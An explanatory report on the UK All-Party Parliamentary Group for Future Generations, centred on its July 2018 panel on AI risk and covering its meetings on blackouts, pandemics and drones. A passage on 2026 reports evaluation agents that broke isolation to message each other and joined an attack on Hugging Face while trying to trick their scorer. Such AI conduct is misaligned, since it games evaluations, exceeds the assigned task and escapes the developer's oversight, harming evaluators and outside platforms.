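# Meetings and speakers on AI and existential risk at the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

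## The group and the record of its meetings

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations is an informal group of members of both Houses of the UK Parliament who want Westminster to take more account of people not yet born. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge helped to set it up in October 2017. In 2018 and 2019 the group held a series of meetings in Parliament on large-scale dangers, including pandemics, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. The speakers at the AI meeting, on 19 July 2018, were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientists Edward Felten and Joanna Bryson, and the CSER researcher Shahar Avin. The astronomer Martin Rees chaired the meeting.

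### What an all-party group can do

An all-party parliamentary group, or APPG, brings together MPs and peers from several parties who share an interest in a subject, a region or a country. Parallel Parliament's *Intergenerational Inquiry APPG*, a web page about a separate group with a similar name, gives the usual description of APPGs as informal groups that "have no official status within Parliament". Their only formal tie to Parliament is registration. According to the form that the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group (2024) filled in after the last general election, a group must hold an inaugural meeting, elect its officers and send in the form within 28 days, with a statement of purpose of no more than 50 words. Groups from the previous parliament must go through the same process as new ones.

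An APPG can invite ministers and experts to speak, circulate briefings, and run an inquiry and publish the results. It cannot compel anyone to attend or hand over a document, and the government does not have to reply to it. By contrast, one of the Houses appoints a select committee and gives it a clerk. The committee can send for persons, papers and records, and the government normally answers its reports.

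Select committees also publish much fuller records of their meetings than APPGs do. For one committee session on 25 November 2025, the House of Commons (2025) published the names of the eight MPs present, the witnesses' names and posts, the numbered questions and a link to the video. The public record of an ordinary APPG speaker meeting is limited to what the organisers choose to write up.

### The student paper behind the group

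The idea for the group came from three members of the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, a student society that CSER had helped to create in 2016. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, examined how other countries give future people a voice and what Britain might copy. (The date is that of a reprint; the research came before the group.)

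Jones and colleagues were concerned with catastrophic risk. They used a 2016 report's definition of a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event or process that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or more, or do comparable damage. Existential risks are the subset that would end human civilisation or drive humanity extinct. Other writers, including Bostrom, also count the permanent loss of humanity's future potential, even if some people survive. Jones and colleagues also distinguished ongoing risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, from emerging ones, which may be unlikely today but will become more likely. They classed AI as an emerging risk, along with synthetic biology and geoengineering.

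They argued that governments neglect such risks for reasons that have little to do with party. When a country spends its own money on reducing a global danger, the benefit spreads across the world and goes largely to people who do not yet exist and so cannot vote.

The students then compared six institutions, in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales. The powerful ones had not lasted. Israel's Commission for Future Generations, founded in 2001, could in effect veto legislation. Members of the Knesset came to resent its power to interfere in their work, and nobody replaced the first commissioner when the five-year term ended. Hungary's commissioner handled more than 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successfully, until a new constitution merged the office with others and cut its powers. Finland's Committee for the Future, which has little formal power, has existed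 since 1993. Only one of the six had explicitly considered catastrophic or existential risk.

This left Jones and colleagues with a dilemma. Politicians abolish bodies that are strong enough to protect future generations and tolerate only those that are too weak to do so. The students chose what was feasible, reasoning that a small step is better than none, but conceded that their proposals might not be nearly enough. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, which worked on the links between democratic government and sustainability, counted seven recommendations, the first of which was an APPG. A select committee on future generations was a later goal.

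The group's lack of power was therefore part of the plan, and it would be unfair to judge its meetings as committee hearings. Jones and colleagues expected an APPG to make the subject more visible and build support across parties. They also acknowledged that charities, campaigners and commercial interests can lobby through APPGs. Such a group needs outside help to do its work, so they suggested CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, as possible backers. Each institute supplied one of the four speakers at the AI meeting.

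### From student project to paid secretariat

At its inaugural meeting the group elected two Labour MPs, Daniel Zeichner (Cambridge) as chair and Bambos Charalambous as vice chair. The Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan and Rees, a crossbench peer and co-founder of CSER, became officers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2017) published an account of the evening's talks. Rees said that most children born now will still be alive in the 22nd century, and complained that even medieval governments seemed to plan further ahead than modern ones. Simon Beard, a research associate at CSER, used AI as an example of a technology whose true potential may stay unknown for years, although people are in a strong position to influence its development now. Beard said that developers were already debating how to make such technologies safe, and that regulators needed help to learn from that debate.

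CSER said openly that the group would allow it to challenge short-termism directly and to promote "more productive discussions about future generations, and hence existential risk". It also believed that this was the first such group founded by parliamentarians rather than by governments or civil society. The group held its public launch on 22 January 2018, with Zeichner and seventeen other MPs and peers as members. At that time, CSER described it as the creation of Cambridge students, who were also running its secretariat, the outside staff who organise an APPG's meetings and papers (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2018). This second account fits the other evidence better, since three students did the research that proposed the group and one of them, Natalie Jones, was among its first coordinators.

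Accounts of the group's purpose differ in emphasis. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *New APPG for Cross-Party Dialogue on Future Generations* (2017) quoted an aim to raise the profile of issues that affect future generations and find ways of giving them representation, which did not mention technology. In a newspaper article that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reproduced in part, the student founders wrote of a focus on "extreme technological risks". The group's own website covers both, listing climate change and public health alongside catastrophic and existential risks as subjects that urgent business tends to crowd out.

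Students and volunteers ran the secretariat until March 2019. The fullest account of the years since is *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* by weeatquince (2025), the user name of Sam Hilton, a former civil service policy adviser. In late 2018 the outgoing secretariat chose Hilton and a colleague, Caroline, to run the group together, and they started as paid staff the following March. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*, the secretariat was for a time formally based at the Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank that Hilton co-directed.

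The change of staff affected the choice of subjects. Sam Hilton writes that the sessions followed the members' interests but also matched Hilton's own, which were long-term decision-making in government, national risk management and preparation for pandemics. After Caroline took over most of the work in 2022, the group moved towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Neither list includes AI, and the student-run year of 2018 is the most important for what the group's speakers told Parliament about it.

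By the end of 2022 the secretariat depended on one person. Early in 2024 Caroline went to the United States because of a family emergency, there was no money to hire a replacement, and in March 2024 the group lost its registration. It would have had to register again that summer anyway because of the general election. Caroline began to revive the group in mid-2025. It re-registered and has held events again since November 2025, including one in December with a cross-party group on strategic foresight in the Ukrainian parliament. Hilton mentions new officers without naming them; Parliament's Register of APPGs is the authoritative source for their names.

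### The meetings and their dates

The APPG for Future Generations published a list of its past events from June 2018 to September 2019, with the topic and month of each but no speakers. The table below combines that list with CSER's accounts. A dash means that these sources give no speakers for the event.

| Date | Topic | Chair and speakers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Inaugural meeting, with talks on extreme technological risk and responsible innovation | Martin Rees, Simon Beard, Julius Weitzdörfer |
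| June 2018 | Infrastructure resilience and "black sky" hazards (events that could knock out power and other essential services over a wide area for a long time) | – |
| 19 July 2018 | Long-term AI risks, under the title "How do we make AI safe for humans?" | Martin Rees (chair), Edward Felten, Joanna Bryson, Nick Bostrom, Shahar Avin |
| 27 November 2018 (September in the group's list) | Biotechnologies and pandemics | – |
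| November 2018 | Environmental resource management | – |
| December 2018 | Nuclear risks and global governance | – |
| May 2019 | Negative emissions technologies, which remove carbon dioxide from the air | – |
| June 2019 | Drones, swarming and the future of warfare | – |

The list ends with a September 2019 round-table on long-term thinking in policy, which began a longer inquiry into the subject. Hilton's team conducted interviews and held more events for the inquiry but had not published its report by December 2025.

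*Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, the APPG for Future Generations' own summary of the AI meeting, gives the date as 19 July 2017, but the correct year is 2018. The group did not exist in July 2017, and its events list puts the meeting in July 2018. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk places it on a Thursday, which 19 July was in 2018 but not in 2017. The speech that Bryson (2018) posted online in July 2018 confirms the year. In it, Bryson disagrees with something Barack Obama had said "this week" and argues that a higher minimum wage would be better than a basic income. Obama had raised the idea of a universal income in a lecture in Johannesburg on 17 July 2018, two days before the meeting.

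The date of the pandemics meeting is uncertain. The group's list puts it in September 2018, but CSER gives 27 November. November is the better guess, because CSER gives an exact day and the group's website has the wrong year for another meeting. The group may have planned the meeting for September and then postponed it. In July CSER had announced further events for that year on biotechnologies, environmental resources and nuclear risks, in that order, but a pandemics meeting in either month would fit that sequence. The order of the group's list does not rule out September either.

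### What survives of the meetings

The AI meeting is the best documented, but not all of its write-ups are independent. The summaries by the group and by CSER share whole sentences and are two edits of one account by the organisers. Only CSER's version gives the location as the Attlee Suite. The group's version lists the APPG on Artificial Intelligence, a separate body, as joint host and includes Bryson's argument that companies should stay liable for the AI products they sell, both of which CSER's version omits.

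Bryson's own text is a better source for Bryson's part of the evening than the organisers' paraphrase. It appears to be speaking notes, since it still has two alternative wordings in brackets at one point, and the words spoken may have differed. Bryson also added a postscript with two corrections to Bostrom's talk, which came next on the programme and left Bryson no chance to reply. No comparable text from Felten, Bostrom or Avin has been found, so readers depend on the organisers' paraphrase for their arguments. For the series as a whole, there is also one report by an eyewitness from outside the organising bodies.

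The secretariat's impact reports from 2020 and 2021 describe how parliamentarians responded, and Hilton's retrospective revisits the reports' claims several years later. All three come from someone who worked for the group and had reason to show funders what their money had achieved, although Hilton is often critical of the results. Hansard, the official record of debates in both Houses, is independent of the group but does not cover APPG meetings. It can show that a peer spoke about extreme risks in a later debate, but not that the peer had heard about them from Bostrom or another of the group's speakers.

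No transcript, recording or attendance list has been found for any of the 2018 meetings. Parliamentarians' participation is the least documented part. Neither summary of the AI meeting names any MP or peer except Rees or includes any questions from the audience.

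## The July 2018 meeting on making AI safe

The group held the evening meeting jointly with the APPG on Artificial Intelligence. Rees opened it by asking the audience to look past the current excitement about AI and consider how people in the 22nd century would see it, since some of those in the room might live that long. Neither organiser recorded Rees taking a side in the argument that followed.

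That argument depended on distinguishing narrow AI, which works in one defined domain such as chess or driving, from general AI, which could handle most kinds of intellectual task. The four speakers disagreed about whether general AI was coming, and so about what Parliament should prepare for. Felten directed the Princeton centre where Bryson was a researcher, and Bryson and Avin co-authored a report on malicious uses of AI.

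### Narrow AI and the case against an explosion

Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer in Barack Obama's White House, spoke first. Felten said the future was uncertain but thought narrow systems were the most likely path. According to CSER's report of the talk, AI would replace human intelligence in one domain after another, causing a small shock each time, while people kept coordinating the systems and developing new ones. Progress might be dramatic, but it would be broadly linear, with no "intelligence explosion".

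The mathematician I. J. Good described such an explosion in 1965, in a passage that Felten quoted in a January 2018 blog post for Princeton CITP, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and those could design better ones again. Good thought that this would "unquestionably" leave human intelligence far behind.

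The organisers give Felten's conclusion without the reasoning, which Felten had set out in the next post on the Princeton CITP blog. The argument rests on computer chess. Chess skill is measured by Elo rating, and a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time. The ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. But if the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows over time T roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, so machines would improve themselves without causing an intelligence explosion.

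Felten admitted that nobody can know whether machine design has such diminishing returns, and claimed only that it was "very plausible". This casts doubt on Good's "unquestionably", but doesn't show that an explosion is impossible. Felten had also written that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment on the first Princeton CITP post, pointing out that annual population growth had risen over history from about 0.001% to 1%. Christiano accepted that growth must slow eventually, but asked whether it could first reach 10% or even 100% a year.

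For policymakers, Felten paired three fears to drop with three to keep:

- Machines will not seize control, but people may lose it by building systems too complex and interconnected for anyone to understand or secure.
- Machines will not attack humans, but humans will use machines to attack one another, for instance with autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare.
- Machines will not oppress humans, but humans will build machines that serve as "engines of oppression", through surveillance and social control.

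Felten took a similar view of work. He saw little evidence that people would run out of jobs, but plenty that many workers would fail to keep up with the demand for new skills. He thought governments should experiment with remedies while these problems were still growing slowly, because they had no other way to gain the experience they would need later.

### Intelligence as physical work

Bryson agreed that a runaway "singularity" was very unlikely, but for a different reason from Felten's. In the text of the talk, Bryson held that no intelligence is more general than Bayes' law, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, and that AI already surpassed natural intelligence "in every regard". In Bryson's view, the limits on AI come from physics. Intelligence is the transformation of perception into action, and it depends on computation, which takes time, energy and space. People who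 mistake computation for pure mathematics expect AI to be omniscient and eternal.

The number of plans an agent could search grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that chooses from 100 possible actions at each step has 10,000 plans to consider for two steps and a million for three. There are more 35-move games of chess than atoms in the universe. Running many computations at once saves time but not energy, and it needs more space. Bryson inferred that no single algorithm could solve all of AI, so investors were in a continuing arms race rather than a race to discover that algorithm.

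This is a good argument against an all-knowing machine, but a weaker one against a machine much more capable than people, because the physical limits may lie far above the human brain. Bryson's history of intelligence makes that worry harder to dismiss. Bryson called language the first AI and writing one of the best examples of a leap to superintelligence, and said humans dominate other species because they are good at sharing computation. Another large gain in computation might matter as much. Bryson replied that many such steps, seen together, look like a slope, and that eight billion educated and connected people are already a radical change in computing power.

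Most of the talk was about that slope. AI gives individuals new powers but also makes them easier to replace, and Bryson expected inequality to rise as a result. The number of bank tellers had risen after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Customers contacted the bank RBS more after it introduced chatbots, but the bots handled all the easy questions and some support staff could not help with the rest. Bryson wanted unemployment insurance and access to education for people whom AI would repeatedly move into and out of jobs.

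The organisers' account of Bryson's remarks on liability probably comes from another occasion. The APPG for Future Generations reports Bryson concluding that people and companies must stay responsible for AI products, because the justice system rewards and dissuades humans, not machines, and that reducing liability for systems companies cannot predict or maintain would reward poor engineering. Almost the same sentences appear in Bryson's *250 words of advice on AI policy to the UK* (2017), a summary of testimony to the APPG on Artificial Intelligence. There Bryson also answered the objection that nobody can inspect a neural network by saying that auditors can check an accountant's work without examining the accountant's neurons. APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017) dates the session at which Bryson testified to 11 September 2017, ten months before the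 July meeting. In the July text, Bryson called human accountability the key role of legislation and then added, "I won't speak further about that now." Bryson may have returned to the subject in answer to a question, but the wording is so close that copying is more likely.

Both organisers also left out the claim in Bryson's text that AI was "already producing existential threats, like the break up of the EU and NATO". Bryson offered no evidence for this, and meant threats to the existence of institutions, whereas the hosts usually meant threats to humanity. The organisers also attributed to Bryson an objection that isn't in the text, that a basic income would erode the importance of individuals and their communities. The text does say that work binds a community together, but the reason it gives for higher minimum wages is that they are a proven way to get money to more people.

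### The case for planning for general AI

Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, spoke third and contradicted both previous speakers. He said there was a very real chance that a superior general AI would emerge in the next few decades, and cited deep learning as evidence. Programmers once had to break a problem into parts and write rules for each, he said, but the new algorithms learned from raw data and could handle a far wider range of problems. He therefore considered past successes with narrow systems a poor guide to what might come next.

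According to the APPG for Future Generations' write-up, Bostrom said that the risks deserved attention "even if we believe this is unlikely". CSER's write-up does not include that clause. With the clause, Bostrom needed to persuade the audience only that general AI was possible and the potential loss enormous, whereas his case otherwise depends more heavily on the forecast.

Bostrom named three challenges for policymakers. The first was control. Developers need a way to ensure that algorithms keep doing what people intend, however powerful they become. Without one, Bostrom thought it virtually certain that such systems would eventually harm humanity, and research on the problem was far too underfunded for a risk of that size. The second was coordination between countries. People have long turned inventions into weapons and tools of oppression, and they already have nuclear weapons that could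 destroy humanity, so a race for geopolitical advantage through AI should frighten them.

Bostrom's third challenge was that people might mistreat AI systems. Many people accept that animals as simple as laboratory mice can suffer and have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Bostrom saw no reason to deny digital minds the same concern. The immediate difficulty was that nobody had criteria for when to start worrying. He did not claim that machines in 2018 could suffer, and he allowed that good criteria might show there was nothing to worry about yet.

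In the postscript to the July text, Bryson disputed two of Bostrom's points that neither organiser reports. Bostrom had apparently cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a case of explosive growth that overcame the difficulty of search. Bryson replied that progress at Go had been linear and that it had been possible to predict to within a few months when programs would pass human players. She added that people design games like Go to be fun, so their search spaces may be unusually easy.

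The other dispute was over the history of AI safety. According to Bryson, Bostrom said that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years, at a few places such as Oxford and Berkeley. Bryson called this false, because engineers had worked on software safety for decades and Bryson's own doctorate, defended in 2001, was about systems engineering for human-like AI. The organisers, by contrast, reported that Bostrom called the control problem a well-established academic field. Bryson and Bostrom disagreed partly about what counts as AI safety. Bryson included all work on making systems behave reliably, while Bostrom was concerned with systems that might become more capable than their makers.

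### Four places to govern AI

Both organisers put Avin last, although Bryson's text thanks Avin for discussing their joint report as if Avin had already spoken. Bryson may have written the thanks in advance or added them before posting the text.

Avin declined to choose one danger. Some risks are near and others distant, usually because people will need years of study just to learn how to prevent them. Some come from what the technology can do and others from malicious users. Harm can also emerge from the economy or the global security system without any person or machine being to blame. Because the risks varied so much, Avin recommended looking at four levels where governments could act, and judged those levels very differently.

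| Level | Avin's judgement in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Regulation is very unlikely to work, because ideas spread freely |
| Hardware | Far easier to regulate, because computing power is concentrated in some countries, but governments know too little about how people use it |
| Data | Already a subject of public debate, and most people think governments could do better |
| Talent | Close to the ordinary business of government, which educates and employs people |

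The APPG for Future Generations' account includes a criticism that CSER's omits: governments treated AI education as a matter of industrial strategy and growth, and paid little attention to risk. Avin thought Britain was well placed to help build international norms and teach the next generation of engineers. CSER's account includes a joke that people like to hear content in a British accent, where the group's account refers to "soft power and cultural capital". However, Britain's engineers could easily leave, and the country might then lose its advantage.

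### What the speakers disagreed about

The panelists disagreed about whether general AI was likely enough within a few decades for governments to plan for it in 2018. Bostrom said it was. Felten thought narrow AI was much more likely and wanted policy to start from there. Bryson rejected the framing, arguing that AI was already general in the sense that mattered but would never make the leap people feared. Avin's advice applied whether or not general AI was likely to arrive that soon.

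They also disagreed about where the danger lay, though less than it appears from the exchange. Felten and Bryson saw the danger in what people do with machines. Bostrom's control problem concerns the machine itself, which might act against its makers' intentions even if nobody misused it. But Bostrom also warned about what people might do in an arms race, which is very close to Felten's warning about weapons, and Felten also feared a loss of control through complexity. They differed mainly on whether a system might pursue something its makers never wanted, and do it well enough that they could not stop it.

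Much of the advice is sound on either view. Governments need people who can understand and secure complicated AI systems, whether those systems are narrow or general. Agreements on autonomous weapons would reduce the harm from narrow AI and might slow a race towards general AI. Keeping companies liable gives them a reason to test any product, and better information on the use of computing power would help a regulator address both Felten's worries and Bostrom's.

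Felten's plan to learn by experiment is more fragile because it relies on problems arriving as small shocks from which a society can recover. If the first serious failure of a general system were irreversible, people would learn from it too late. Large spending on the control problem is hard to justify without some belief in general AI, although part of that research would also help with the problem Felten raised of systems that nobody understands. Bostrom's question about digital minds depends on whether a machine can have interests, not on either forecast.

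### The forecasts in 2026

Felten's forecast of narrow systems has failed. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) sets out rules for using its Claude models in health, in finance and in taking physical actions autonomously, and describes Claude as having taken on "longer, more independent work" over the past year. Bryson had agreed with Felten that nobody would combine every human ability in one system and give it an ape's motives. Developers have gone a long way towards combining those abilities, though the systems' motives are not an ape's. Bostrom was right that algorithms able to learn from raw data would lead well beyond single domains.

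Whether an intelligence explosion will follow is a separate question, because Felten's argument from chess is about diminishing returns and could apply to general systems too. The philosopher David Thorstad agreed with the sceptics, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. His paper came out two years before the agents of 2026, so it cannot settle how they will affect the pace of research. Felten's warnings about human misuse have held up much better. Anthropic reports that state media outlets and government propaganda offices have used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites.

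An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is relevant to the fear of losing control. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traced the attack to efforts to trick the evaluation's automated scorer, often by agents whose tasks were impossible. The attacking agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know at the time what its agents were doing.

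Felten had contrasted machines that seize control with people who lose it, and the incident has elements of both. The agents communicated through a shared software store that its makers had not designed to keep users apart, which is the kind of overlooked connection Felten feared. They were also pursuing a goal in a way their developer never intended, which is Bostrom's control problem. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, a coordinating role that Felten had expected people to keep.

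The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched did not join in, and those that did were trying to get a passing score, not power over humanity. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI also chose the dates that outsiders could examine, and METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

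The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly supports Avin's judgement about hardware. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Lawmakers found computation a workable way to identify the models that needed the most scrutiny, and the duty to notify gives them some of the knowledge Avin said they lacked. However, the rule regulates developers and does not restrict who may own or use the chips.

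Bostrom's question about digital minds sounded the most remote in 2018, but companies now argue about it in public. In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose, not ordinary frustration or dark creative themes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The policy does not explicitly cite "model welfare", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) points out, and the ban should not be read as a finding that Claude can suffer.

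Anthropic has also expressed its uncertainty in the document it uses to shape Claude's values. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at its competitor Microsoft, attacked that document a few weeks before the ban. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argued that AIs are not conscious and that consciousness probably requires a living body. If a company trains a model on doubts about the model's moral status, the model will repeat those doubts, and the repetition is evidence only of the training. Suleyman's greater worry was that a system that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. After the ban, he called attempts to protect models' welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

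If Suleyman is right, Bostrom's first and third challenges are in tension. Neither write-up of the 2018 meeting mentions this possibility. The point about circular evidence is convincing. The objection about control applies to what developers teach a model about itself, but much less to a rule on how customers may treat it. Suleyman also concedes that the science of consciousness is unsettled, which makes the flat denial that any AI is conscious hard to defend. Bostrom had asked for criteria for deciding such cases, and neither a ban on cruelty nor a denial of consciousness provides them.

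## Other meetings on catastrophic risk and who spoke at them

The July 2018 panel is the group's only known event with AI as its main subject. At other meetings, speakers listed AI among other dangers or discussed its use in weapons. The group's speakers on catastrophe mostly discussed power cuts, disease and war.

### The inaugural meeting and the launch

According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Rees said at the inaugural meeting in October 2017 that many past generations had looked ahead with optimism, but that people now had to be far more pessimistic about the prospects they were creating. Beard was less pessimistic and wanted regulators to shape technologies such as AI early.

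The public launch followed on 22 January 2018. In a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), Sam Hilton, then a civil servant, recalls about forty people in a room meant for thirty. The fullest account is *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* by Angus Hanton, co-founder of the Intergenerational Foundation, which campaigns for fairness between older and younger people. Hanton reports that Rees named three technological risks: biological, cyber and AI. He does not say that Rees ranked them or explained how AI might cause a disaster. Rees seems to have spent at least as long on the loss of other species, and on the claim that politicians would act only when a large public movement forced them to, as had happened with gay rights and racial equality.

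David Runciman, the head of Cambridge's politics department, explained why such a movement would struggle. Democracy gives power to people who are alive now, and most of them prefer immediate benefits, or "jam today". Runciman also doubted that seeking consensus would help, because a cause that everyone mildly supports gets drowned out, and the most important decisions are always contentious. This advice was awkward for an all-party group, which needs members from rival parties and cannot easily oppose any of them.

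Marcel Szabó, a former Hungarian ombudsman for future generations, trusted the law more and cited Germany's constitutional court. This partly answers Runciman, because courts do not depend on the votes of the living as ministers do. But Hungary had already cut the powers of Szabó's old office by rewriting its constitution. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, a crossbench peer, blamed a change in moral language. She argued that patriotic duty had led to the First World War and discredited the idea of duty, and that by the 1960s people talked mainly about rights, which the unborn cannot claim.

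Hanton noticed that nobody mentioned housing, pensions or public debt, areas where older people had arguably treated younger ones badly within living memory. Hanton guessed that the organisers wanted to keep attention on people not yet born.

### Power cuts and pandemics

The group's main series of talks, "Managing Technological Risk", began on 5 June 2018 with a talk on "black sky" hazards. Lord Harris described several ways Britain might lose electricity over a wide area for a long time, including a cyberattack, a solar storm and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. On a smaller scale, Storm Desmond had disrupted electricity supplies to more than 100,000 people in 2015, and in 1996 the police had foiled an IRA plot against six substations serving London.

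Most of the harm would come from systems people don't think of as electrical. Hospitals have generators, but the water and transport they rely on do not. Sewage pumps seldom have a protected supply, and the batteries in mobile phone masts last only a few hours. Harris thought the army was too small to keep order nationwide. He blamed a long drive for efficiency, which had cut costs by removing spare capacity. CSER's account includes no estimate of how likely such a failure was, so the argument depended on how bad it would be, much as Bostrom's did six weeks later.

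Julius Weitzdörfer of CSER followed with a scheme of three "tragedies" that he had also used at the inaugural meeting. In the tragedy of the commons, nobody invests enough in what everyone shares. In the tragedy of the horizon, leaders put off distant problems. In the tragedy of the uncommons, people pay too little attention to rare or unexpected events. He wanted Britain to help renew the contract for Europe's solar monitoring satellites, which are vital for any substantial warning of a solar flare, and to keep working with the EU on connections between power grids. Britain expected those connections to supply 20% of its electricity and would depend on them to restart its network after a total loss of power.

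The pandemics meeting on 27 November 2018 had three speakers, and CSER's *APPG Future Generations* (2019) reports their arguments. David Heymann, who had led the World Health Organization's response to SARS in 2003, argued that Britain protects itself by paying for health care abroad. SARS spread around the world from one sick doctor in a Hong Kong hotel, and outbreaks often start because of poor infection control in hospitals. Heymann therefore defended Britain's legal commitment to spend 0.7% of its national income on aid.

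Piers Millett of FHI spoke about biotechnology, which helps both defenders and attackers. Researchers at Novartis had used digital sequencing and synthetic biology to make a vaccine for a new strain of influenza in a week. However, a new vaccine still has to go through testing and approval, and companies in the EU, unlike those in the United States, had no general legal protection if an untested treatment did harm in an emergency. The same techniques also make biological weapons easier to build. Locking up a dangerous pathogen is no longer enough, because someone who knows enough about the organism can synthesise it elsewhere. Avin had made a similar point about algorithms in July, when he advised against trying to regulate ideas that spread freely. Millett's answer was that people who come across dangerous information need somebody to call. In surveys, only half of the organisations aware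 of the problem knew where to find help, and Britain had no such contact point.

Catherine Rhodes of CSER assumed that defences would eventually fail and argued that trust would help a country recover. Indonesia had stopped sharing influenza samples with the international monitoring system because it thought it was getting too little in return. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, seven industrial states had advance contracts with vaccine makers and dominated the world's supply. Most people in Britain did not know that the country had a pandemic plan, and Rhodes feared that measures such as using community buildings as mortuaries might look like a lack of preparation if they came as a surprise. COVID-19 reached Britain a little over a year later, and rich countries again bought most of the early vaccine.

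Much less is known about the meetings on environmental resources and nuclear weapons. The APPG for Future Generations gives only a title and a month for the nuclear event, so its list doesn't show whether the speakers covered the use of AI in nuclear command systems. *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge case study for the national assessment of university research, reports five events in the series and talks by Avin, Beard, Rhodes and Weitzdörfer. The other three spoke on AI, pandemics and infrastructure, so Beard probably spoke at the environmental or the nuclear meeting.

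### Drones and autonomous weapons

The drone meeting on 11 June 2019 was the closest in subject to the AI panel. It lasted an hour, and the speakers were David Hambling, a journalist who wrote the book *Swarm Troopers*, and Sebastian Brixey-Williams, programme director at BASIC, a think tank that works on nuclear disarmament. CSER's *APPG for Future Generations* (2019) records their remarks as notes and gives no sources for the figures, so the figures are best read as the speakers' claims at that date.

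Hambling began by saying that few countries could afford a large surveillance drone such as the Reaper, which cost about $17 million. The American Switchblade, a small drone that carries a warhead and destroys itself on impact, cost about $70,000 and fitted in a backpack. The US military had bought more than 4,000 but kept them for valuable targets because of the cost. MITRE, an American research organisation, had used 3D printing and similar techniques to build a comparable drone for $2,000. Poland, Turkey, Belarus, Ukraine and Azerbaijan were making their own versions, and many makers hoped to export them.

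Hambling said that ISIS had modified consumer drones to drop bombs during the battle for Mosul, that Houthi forces in Yemen had armed drones based on hobby kits, and that an armed drone had turned up with a Mexican cartel. In Ukraine in 2017, by his account, a single drone destroyed 70,000 tons of munitions in one dump. That case is important to the argument because the drone needed only enough explosive to set the munitions alight. By the same reasoning, Hambling said, a coordinated attack on several substations might overload the electricity grid and cause the long blackout that Harris had described a year earlier.

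Both armies in the war in Ukraine have used cheap drones in enormous numbers since 2022, which supports the forecast about price. The claims about autonomy were less well supported in 2019. Hambling said that prototype drones with deep learning could tell sharks from swimmers with 90% reliability, compared with 20% for a human operator. CSER's text still has an editor's comment mark beside the 20% figure, so someone may have queried it. Even if both figures are right, spotting a shark is much simpler than judging whether a person is a lawful target.

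Hambling defined swarming as drones coordinating with one another rather than merely flying at the same time, so that one operator could control thousands. Intel had flown more than 1,000 drones in light shows, and the largest military display, by China, had involved 200. Light shows are weak evidence of swarming in this sense because the drones can follow preplanned routes, though they do show that one team can keep a thousand drones in the air together.

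Hambling also mentioned *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film by arms control campaigners in which swarms use facial recognition to hunt down and kill individuals, and said that the technology to do this already existed. Cameras, face recognition and small explosives did exist, but CSER's account includes no evidence that anyone had combined them into a swarm that worked reliably against people trying to hide.

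CSER's notes do not address a tension in the talk. Hambling said that forces may use the Switchblade where they might not use less precise weapons, because an operator sees the target close up and can call off the attack. An operator in charge of thousands of drones could not do that for each one. A swarm would therefore lose the feature that made the weapon acceptable, unless software made the decision to abort.

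Brixey-Williams spoke about drones at sea, which had received much less attention. The United States had a promising prototype underwater drone, called SHARK, for hunting submarines. A Chinese company, Oceanalpha, had released a video of 56 small boats moving precisely enough to write Chinese characters on the water. The company presented this as commercial, but Brixey-Williams said many observers took it as a display of what China could do in a sea battle.

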